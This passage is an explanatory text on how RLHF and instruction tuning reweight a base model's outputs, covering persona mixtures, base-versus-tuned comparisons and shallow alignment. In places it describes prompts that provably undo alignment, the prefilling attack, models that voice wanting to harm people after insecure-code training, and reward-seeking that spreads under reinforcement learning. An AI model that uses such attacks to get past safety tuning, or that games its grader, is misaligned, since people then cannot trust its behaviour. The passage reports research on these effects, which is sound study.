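An exponential is always above zero, so anything the starting model could write remains possible after tuning. Only an infinitely negative reward would reduce a text's probability to exactly zero, and an ordinary reward model gives finite scores. Korbak and colleagues discuss a target that would require such a reward, for a chatbot that must never swear, in which every text with a curse word gets probability zero and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

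Tuning does not change the odds between two continuations with the same reward. If the starting model favours one of two equally scored explanations by five to one, so does the optimum. The starting model's preferences therefore remain wherever the reward model scores continuations equally, including when one contains a factual slip that raters overlook. If raters also favour familiar wording, which adds the term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}$ to their ratings, and the base model is the starting model, the formula raises its probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this squares them, as in the example of the three coffee jokes.

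The formula also explains why DPO needs no reward model. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta\, h(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $h$ is the change in the answer's log-probability. $Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other.

RLHF usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, and the formula doesn't describe instruction tuning. With unlimited data and training, instruction tuning would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, whatever the base model had preferred. In practice the updates are small and the demonstrations are few, so the base model still has an influence, which the formula doesn't quantify. The examples below skip instruction tuning and apply the reweighting directly to a base model.

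### A worked example with a careless prompt

Suppose a base model gives a good answer a probability of 0.10, a wrong answer 0.30 and a list of further questions 0.60. The rewards are 2, 0 and −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probabilities by $e^{4} \approx 54.6$, 1 and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, which gives 5.46, 0.30 and 0.08. Dividing each product by their total, 5.84, gives the new probabilities.

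Now suppose a prompt full of errors and confusion lowers the good answer's base probability to 0.001 and leaves the other two answers at 0.599 and 0.400. The rewards and multipliers stay the same.

| Continuation | Ordinary prompt, before | Ordinary prompt, after | Careless prompt, before | Careless prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.85 |
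| More questions | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.08 |

Tuning makes the good answer about 77 times as likely under the careless prompt and nine times as likely under the ordinary one. The tuned model still gives the wrong answer most of the time under the careless prompt. Tuning adds 4 to the log odds of the good answer over the wrong one, whatever the prompt, but the careless prompt subtracts 5.3.

The outcome depends heavily on the price of the KL penalty.

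| $\beta$ | Good answer, ordinary prompt | Good answer, careless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the good answer's reward is 2 higher than the wrong answer's, raters prefer the good answer by 7.4 to 1. Tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving the good answer rather than the wrong one by 7.4 at $\beta = 1$, by $7.4^2$ at $\beta = 0.5$ and by $7.4^4$ at $\beta = 0.25$. Strong tuning (a small $\beta$) therefore makes the model far more consistent than the raters, and it can overcome a very unfavourable prompt, but it also amplifies the reward model's mistakes by the same power.

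These numbers are invented, and real prompts may shift the odds far less. The calculation assumes that the reward model gives each answer the same score under both prompts, and that training reached the optimum for each prompt. But RLHF trains on a limited set of prompts, and for a prompt unlike any of them, the formula gives only the target for further training on that prompt.

### What sampling can hide

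The formula describes the model's full distribution, but the software that runs the model may not draw from all of it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, such as 0.9.

If each continuation in the example were a single token, both methods would return the good answer every time under the ordinary prompt. The wrong answer would still have a probability of 0.05, but it would never appear, however many samples were drawn. Under the careless prompt, greedy decoding would return the wrong answer every time. The model would therefore seem to switch from perfect to useless, although its probabilities had changed continuously.

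Truncation works on one token at a time, so it doesn't reliably remove bad answers from longer texts. A fluent wrong answer can consist entirely of fairly likely words.

### The model as a mixture of writers

The example simply assumed that a careless prompt makes good answers less likely. One explanation is that a base model has learned from many kinds of writer and uses the prompt to work out which kind it is continuing. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the model as a mixture,

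$$P(s) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(s),$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of text from one source or persona and $w_i$ is its weight before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule makes each weight proportional to $w_i\, P_i(s)$. Personas that would probably have written the prompt gain weight.

Suppose there are two personas, a careful writer and a careless one, and tuning has put 99% of the weight on the careful one. The careless writer is three times as likely as the careful one to produce each careless line in the prompt. Five such lines multiply the odds in favor of the careless writer by $3^5 = 243$, so the odds of careful to careless change from 99 to 1 to 99 to 243.

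| Careless lines in the prompt | Weight of the careful writer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

The prompt has little effect at first and then a large one. More tuning delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If tuning had given the careful writer a probability of 99.9%, the odds of the careless writer would be ten times lower, but about two more lines of the prompt would offset that.

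RLHF also reweights the mixture of personas. It multiplies each persona's weight by that persona's average value of $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a careful writer and a careless writer start with equal weight, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If every answer from the careful writer scores 2.3 higher than every answer from the careless one, the careful writer ends up with 99% of the weight. Tuning also makes each persona favour its own higher-scoring answers.

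The 29% figure assumes that each line adds new evidence and that the same person writes the prompt and the answer. Both assumptions often fail. Five lines with the same spelling mistake add little more evidence than one or two. A single writer is a natural assumption for a base model continuing a forum post, but a chat template marks the user's text and the reply as coming from different speakers. A tuned model that has seen many careless questions with careful answers may learn that the user's spelling is almost no evidence about the assistant. Each careless line would then be almost as likely with a careful assistant as with a careless one, a ratio close to 1 to 1.

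### When a prompt can always undo tuning

Wolf and colleagues turned the mixture account into a theorem. They score the behaviour in a sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and split the model's distribution into an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = w\, P_- + (1 - w)\, P_+.$$

Any distribution can be split in two, so the theorem depends on two further assumptions. The ill-behaved part must have a negative average score. The two parts must also stay distinguishable, meaning that however many sentences the ill-behaved part has already generated, the KL divergence between their distributions over what comes next exceeds some fixed amount on average.

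Under these assumptions, for any $w$ above zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score down to within any chosen margin of the ill-behaved part's. The prompt is a series of sentences typical of that part. Each sentence adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence for the ill-behaved part, so a long enough series outweighs any starting odds against it, as the careless lines did.

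Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several defences. Choosing the best of several sampled answers does not guarantee good behaviour. If we also assume a limit on how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, a protective instruction at the start of the prompt offers only limited protection, and a user can also misalign the model gradually over a conversation. In tests on LLaMA models, prompts built this way caused bad behaviour, and the prompted model moved closer to the ill-behaved part as the prompt grew. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes undesired behaviour easier to distinguish. If so, tuning would lower the weight of bad behaviour but also reduce the number of sentences needed to bring it back.

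The theorem guarantees such a prompt only when a model's failures come in a consistent pattern, such as a hostile or ignorant persona. It doesn't cover every model with a nonzero chance of bad answers. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its sentences, at random and regardless of what came before, no prompt can make mistakes more likely. This model doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it contains no ill-behaved part that keeps behaving badly.

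The theorem also might not apply to a model trained to recover from its mistakes. If the model had a fixed chance of returning to good behaviour after every bad sentence, longer texts would be less likely to stay bad, and no persistent ill-behaved part would keep a fixed weight. A real model also has a limited context, so a prompt that exists in theory may be too long to use. The theorem shows only that harmful prompts exist, not how often ordinary users write one. It also does not cover further training, which can undo tuning by changing the parameters. A separate "elasticity" theorem addresses that case.

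### The persona selection model

Personas could also explain why tuning affects prompts it never used. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, but InstructGPT's answers improved on new customers' prompts even though its reinforcement learning used only about 31,000 prompts. Tuning must have changed something that many prompts share, and that could be a persona.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. They say this account builds on earlier work by others. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should strengthen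 that character's traits in general, beyond the example's topic.

Pretraining data contains both good and bad code, for example, so a base model may be able to write good code but often write worse code because that is the more likely continuation. Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training mostly draws out this existing ability rather than teaching it from scratch.

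When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models began saying in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This difference is hard to explain if training only teaches the model to copy a coding pattern. A character who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, whereas one who writes it on request may just be following instructions.

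Applied to answer quality, the account predicts that training a model on careful answers in some subjects makes it more careful in others. It also gives a reason to worry when raters reward persuasive errors, because those rewards might strengthen the traits of a character who bluffs.

Chat formatting seems to help select the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, the model continued with file data from a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

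But tuning also affects text outside the Assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax even when the text wasn't formatted as a chat. In another test, the user said they would ask for help with a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads, and with planning a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Asked to continue the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

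Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They consider a strict version, in which fine-tuning is only Bayesian updating over possible writers, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which supports the view that tuning adds little. But in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability that their base models lacked.

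They also set out several views of what exists besides the Assistant. The language model may be a neutral simulator without goals of its own. Training may have added a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona scores well. Or the model may have its own goals and merely play the Assistant. They expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less accurate. They had no sense that this happened in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

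Another weakness of the account is that it can explain away many apparent counterexamples. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is right, told the user it was wrong, and then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal, such behaviour can hardly be evidence against the account.

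### Where in an answer the training signal falls

The model also continues from its own words. A careless opening is evidence of a careless writer, so the first few tokens can determine much of what follows. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) works out what this means for training. Young scores the harm of a complete answer from 0 to 1 and analyzes an objective equivalent to RLHF with harm as a negative reward.

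Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are in place, averaged over the ways the model might finish. Young proves that position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm, which determines how training adjusts the parameters:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The covariance measures whether a change in the parameters would raise the probability of tokens that increase expected harm. Harm settled by earlier tokens is constant at position $t$, so it drops out. The effects of later tokens average out to zero, which leaves only the difference that the token at position $t$ makes to expected harm.

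A small example, using quality instead of harm, shows how the training signal disappears. Suppose a model is equally likely to open carefully or carelessly, a single parameter sets the log-odds, and the expected quality is 0.9 after a careful opening and 0.2 after a careless one. The covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.175$, so training pushes toward the careful opening. If every next token after the careful opening leads to an expected quality of 0.9, the covariance for that token choice is zero and training doesn't favor any of them.

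Young defines the "harm horizon" as the position after which further tokens no longer affect an answer's harmfulness. The training signal is exactly zero after this position, and it is weak at earlier positions where the token makes little difference to expected harm.

The reweighting formula gives the same result without any reference to gradients. Split into single tokens, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}, \qquad V_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t\big].$$

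When the reward no longer depends on the remaining tokens, $V_t$ equals $V_{t-1}$ and the ratio is 1, so even a perfectly trained model continues exactly as the starting model would. This explains a known weakness of tuned models, the prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model finish. The model then starts writing after the point where tuning would have changed the answer.

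Real networks use the same parameters at every position, so training the opening also alters later tokens. In an appendix, Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with expected harm, but this is nearly true by definition, since expected harm is constant beyond the horizon and a constant can't correlate with anything. Only experiments can show whether the side effects help a model recover from a bad opening. Young predicts that they don't, so a tuned model's chance of recovering should be close to the base model's.

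As a remedy, Young proposes training the model on bad openings and rewarding tokens that begin a recovery, such as "Sorry". The optimal model again reweights the base model's probabilities, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model recovers 1% of the time, adding 5 raises this to 60%. If the base model almost never tries to recover, the reward must be much stronger, and the model may lose some fluency or knowledge from the extra changes.

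### From harm to quality

Young's proof applies to any score from 0 to 1 that is a function of the complete answer, so it covers a rescaled quality score as well as a harm score. The horizon may be much later for quality than for harm, however. A refusal in the opening words often settles whether an answer is harmful, whereas a mathematical proof can go wrong in its last line and a clear explanation can become muddled halfway through. When raters reward clarity throughout, every part of an answer can affect the score, and training can act on all of it.

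The horizon also depends on what the reward measures. If a model answers a multiple-choice question and then explains its choice, the first word determines a reward for correctness alone, so the explanation gets no training signal. If the model reasons first, the reasoning can affect the answer, and training can improve it. The theorem therefore still applies to quality, but we shouldn't expect tuning to change only the opening of a response. The tuned and base models should differ most at tokens where a choice affects the score, wherever those occur. Comparing the two models' probabilities by token position can test this.

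The theorem does not apply to instruction tuning, because the loss there covers every token of the demonstrated answer, including those after the outcome is settled. But good demonstrations rarely contain a bad opening, so the model gets little practice at recovering from one. Young's analysis supports adding examples of such recoveries to the training data, which other researchers have already done with success.

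### Training that stops early or drops the penalty

Actual training never quite reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that the ideal distribution may be one that no setting of the model's parameters can represent, so a tuned model can fall short because the reward is wrong or because it doesn't match the target closely enough. They also acknowledge a regularity that their account didn't explain: during RLHF, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For small changes, the reweighting formula does in fact give this relationship. With $\sigma_r^2$ as the variance of the reward under the starting model, the gain is approximately

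$$\Delta r \approx \sigma_r \sqrt{2\, D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

This agreement suggests that the formula describes the early path of training as well as its end point.

Stopping training early probably leaves more of the rare bad continuations than the formula predicts, because the training signal weakens as they become rarer. In the example with two openings, the signal is 0.175 when both are equally likely but only about 0.007 once the careful one has a probability of 99%. Rare failures also seldom appear in the sampled answers, so the reward model rarely penalises them. If a model wrote one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, a continuation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about three times.

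Many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty altogether, which seems to remove the starting model from the formula. An idealised form of reinforcement learning shows why its influence persists. Suppose each continuation's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for a time $\tau$, the distribution is

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau\, r(x, y)}.$$

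This is the reweighting formula with $\tau$ in place of $1/\beta$. Stopping after a finite time has the same effect as a penalty, which fits the over-optimisation experiments, where the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Real training follows this path only roughly, because changing a network's parameters to adjust the probability of one continuation also changes the probabilities of others.

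With unlimited training and no penalty, all the probability would end up on the highest-scoring continuation. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and say it would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They list studies of translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied. A milder version seems to affect current models. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an account of a 2026 podcast, that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman observed that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

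When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, the starting model and the path of training determine how probability is divided among the correct answers, because the objective treats them all equally. In the idealised process, two correct answers keep their original ratio of probabilities. Ordinary gradient updates on a simple table of probabilities tend to widen the gap instead. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and the average reward is 0.5, the more common one gets a push four times as strong. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways the starting point shapes the outcome.

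Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the KL term, more than reward maximisation, explains why RLHF works. They pointed out that training without the term degraded the text, while other methods that minimise a divergence worked well without reinforcement learning. Reasoning runs later succeeded without a KL penalty, which counts against a general version of that claim, but the starting model may still matter. According to 张's report of the conversation with Schulman, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated that mid-training on synthetic reasoning data brings a model 80% of the way to its final state after reinforcement learning.

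### Which traits spread

In the idealised process, the log-odds that an answer has a trait, such as carefulness, flattery or length, rise at a rate equal to the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If raters reward care, and careful answers also tend to be long, long answers will become more common too.

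*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separately measures each training pressure on a trait, and they checked it in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

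Varied training may create one such pressure. Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task for a fixed number of steps. A habit that works on all ten can be reinforced at every step, while a trick that works on only one is reinforced in about a tenth of them. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get a high reward) more likely. In the toy model, such reasoning can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough.

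Useful habits can also spread in this way. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well between environments too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Checking an answer before giving it should transfer for the same reason. Varied training could make a model generally more careful, more inclined to please its grader, or both. As long as the grader rewards only correct answers, both habits lead to similar scores, so we can't tell from training scores alone which one has spread.

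## Comparing base and tuned models word by word

When researchers run a base model and its tuned version on the same text, the two usually predict the same next token. The differences are mostly in stylistic tokens and cluster near the start of the answer. Some researchers conclude that tuning is superficial. This holds up fairly well for tone, format and refusals, but less well for mathematics, where a few changed tokens can decide whether an answer is right.

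### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is a part of what the base model already writes, such as the helpful replies among all forum posts. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and predicted that if tuning mostly teaches a style, a small number of examples should be enough.

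To test this, they trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, using the ordinary instruction-tuning loss and no RLHF. Three quarters of the examples came from the web: highly rated Stack Exchange answers, wikiHow articles and stories from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves, and the remaining 50 examples came from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

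Crowd-workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% with Google's Bard and in 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was tuned from the same base model but on 52,000 examples.

The Alpaca result is the most informative because the other models compared with LIMA started from different base models, so those comparisons mix the effects of pretraining and tuning. Ties count in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. In further tests on a smaller LLaMA model, filtering the training answers for quality raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind improved it little.

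LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included 13 prompts with some degree of malice, answered with full or partial refusals. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, suggests why a small set of good examples may not be enough. A thousand helpful answers could come from a writer who is always helpful, or from one who turns harmful only in situations the examples don't cover. If both writers were equally likely to produce the examples, training on them would not make the model favour the first. The post also objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no results on standard benchmarks, a gap that later researchers filled.

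### Ranking the tuned model's words

LIMA's evidence is indirect because it concerns how little data tuning needs. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes a model's output. Their method has three steps.

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always taking its most likely next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
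3. The researchers look up how highly the base model ranks the token that the tuned model wrote.

A position is called "unshifted" if the base model ranks the tuned model's token first, "marginal" if it ranks it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks it lower. Over 1,000 prompts comparing Llama-2-7B with its tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. At those rates, a 200-token answer would have about 155 tokens that the base model would also have picked, 29 that it ranked second or third, and 16 that it ranked lower.

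The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and words that introduce a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first, along with most of the details about the breed's weight and length. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had received only instruction tuning, had a similarly small share of shifted tokens.

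The comparison makes the base model's task easier, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text. By the time it has to supply "Chihuahua", it is partway through a polite answer that is clearly about to name a dog. The result shows that the base model can fill in the facts after such an opening. On its own, it might have started with another question and never named the dog. Lin and colleagues use this dependence in their own argument, pointing out that the base model fluently produces the answer when given the words "Thank you for asking! The".

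### Why the differences come early

The two models differed most at the start of an answer. As the answer went on, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions fell, and the base model gave the tuned model's tokens more and more probability, approaching 1 near the end. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice ranked better than fifth, on average, among the base model's predictions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that divergence on safety prompts was also concentrated in the first few tokens for Llama and Gemma models.

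This pattern fits Young's proof that the training signal vanishes once the remaining tokens no longer affect the score. But the comparison itself would produce some of the same pattern, because each token of the tuned answer gives the base model more evidence about the kind of writer whose text it is continuing. The base model's predictions should therefore approach the tuned model's even if tuning had changed the predictions at every position equally. Lin and colleagues' curves can't separate the two explanations.

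In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined more directly where the signal lies by training reward models on only the opening part of every answer in several preference datasets.

| Part of each answer kept | Accuracy, Skywork data | Accuracy, RLHFlow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| First 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| First 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| First 33% | | 62.44% |
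| First 25% | 69.92% | |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave the better answer the higher score. Dropping the second half of every answer did not lower accuracy, and with the RLHFlow data it raised it.

The result shows that an answer's opening predicts its label. The ending may still have influenced the label, since the labels in these datasets apply to complete answers and a writer who starts clearly usually continues clearly. The reward models were also small, with about 2 billion parameters, and may have been unable to spot an error deep in an argument regardless of the training data. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may raise test scores while moving models further from what people value.

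### Prompting a base model with three examples

If tuning mostly gives a model a style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example questions with carefully styled answers. Most of the answers engage with the question in a friendly way, list the details point by point and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests other steps.

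GPT-4 graded the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with three plainly worded examples and 4.33 with URIAL. The version tuned with RLHF averaged 4.47, so URIAL closed about 90% of the gap between the bare template and the tuned version. The prefix in the InstructGPT experiment closed about half the gap, by a different measure. With Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored slightly higher than the tuned version, at 4.74 against 4.67.

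The grading may explain part of the jump from plain to styled examples, because two of the six criteria were depth and engagement, and a short, correct answer scores low on both. But factuality also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, so the graders judged that the answers differed in more than tone.

The result did not carry over to stronger models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) retested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

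| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched tuning on the first reply only for the two older models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, it scored at least a point lower than tuning on the first reply and more than three points lower on the second. The second replies were weak partly because URIAL contains no example of a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended its examples to two turns, the second-reply score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt also helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

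Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL helped less than it had seemed to. Lin and colleagues had always picked the most likely token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The bad reputation of base models thus comes partly from random sampling, which sometimes picks one of the many unlikely, poor tokens. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting the researchers tried.

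The base model also responded to the content of the examples, not only their style. When Zhao and colleagues paired each question with an answer to another question of the same type, keeping the style but not the matching content, Mistral's score fell to 6.24, slightly below its score with no examples. With answers from unrelated categories, it fell to 4.13. The base model was apparently imitating a careless assistant whose answers have little to do with the questions.

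### Fewer ways to continue

Tuned models give less varied answers than base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the number of plausible next tokens a model has at an average step. For answers $Y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y \mid x)}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and a model that was always certain of the next token would have one of 1.

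In Llama models, tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. These differences compound with every token. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 3 allows about 3.5 billion openings, while one of 1.2 allows about 38.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models. This is another reason the two differ less at later positions, since their predictions have little room to differ when only one next token is likely. Starting the answer with a few words in a tuned model's style also lowered the base model's branching factor. They suggest that tuning steers a model into predictable kinds of text that it had already learned in pretraining.

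Whether the loss of variety matters depends on what is lost. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) drew five answers to each question from Llama 2 7B and five from its tuned version, using 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data. On the controversial questions, the tuned model's five answers shared about twice as many words as the base model's did. But each was also about eleven times as long, and a single tuned answer often covered points spread across several base answers. Base answers that contained something the tuned answer lacked were usually unhelpful, such as one that consisted of a block of data code.

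Answers to opinion questions changed in the same way. Most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, and different samples often took different sides. The tuned model presented both sides in most samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from "distributional" pluralism, where different answers express different views, to "Overton" pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

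They also tried prompting the base model to produce answers like the tuned model's. With well-chosen examples and hints about the answer's content, the base model's answers were as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's answers were to one another. The hints weaken this result because they provide some of the content the base model was supposed to produce itself. GPT-4 judged which of the missing points were helpful, and because it is also a tuned model, it may undervalue the same things that tuning suppresses.

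Lake and colleagues studied whether useful content survives tuning. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities still match what people do after tuning. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, and measured the probability each model gave to participants' actual responses. In one experiment, people had to decide whether "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

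Base models predicted people's responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family it grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Lower variety can't be the whole reason, because the tuned models' first choices also matched people's responses less often. If tuning had only made the models more certain of the same first choices, that rate wouldn't have changed. Further training doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did.

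The two findings are compatible. An answer that fairly presents both sides of a dispute can be more useful than either side alone without showing how many people hold each view or which mistakes they make. Pretraining, unlike post-training, rewards a model for matching those frequencies. Some of the lost variety is also unrelated to usefulness, since raters favour familiar wording even among equally correct answers.

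### Where style is not enough

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA mostly on requests for advice, explanations and creative writing, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

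$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, about 1.19 when $b = 4$. The curve showed no sign of levelling off after the first thousand examples, although LIMA's results suggest it would. It has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew.

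They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples from the task itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA version solved 14.7% and the task version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the same instructions as in LIMA's evaluation, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the task version's 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

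These results are evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Training on a thousand mathematics problems could raise accuracy either by teaching a model new skills or by making it apply more reliably what it had already learned from worked solutions on the web.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two by restricting which part of the network could change. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. A final matrix, $W$, then converts $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only an adjustment to this last step, so that the scores became

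$$(W + \Delta W)\, h.$$

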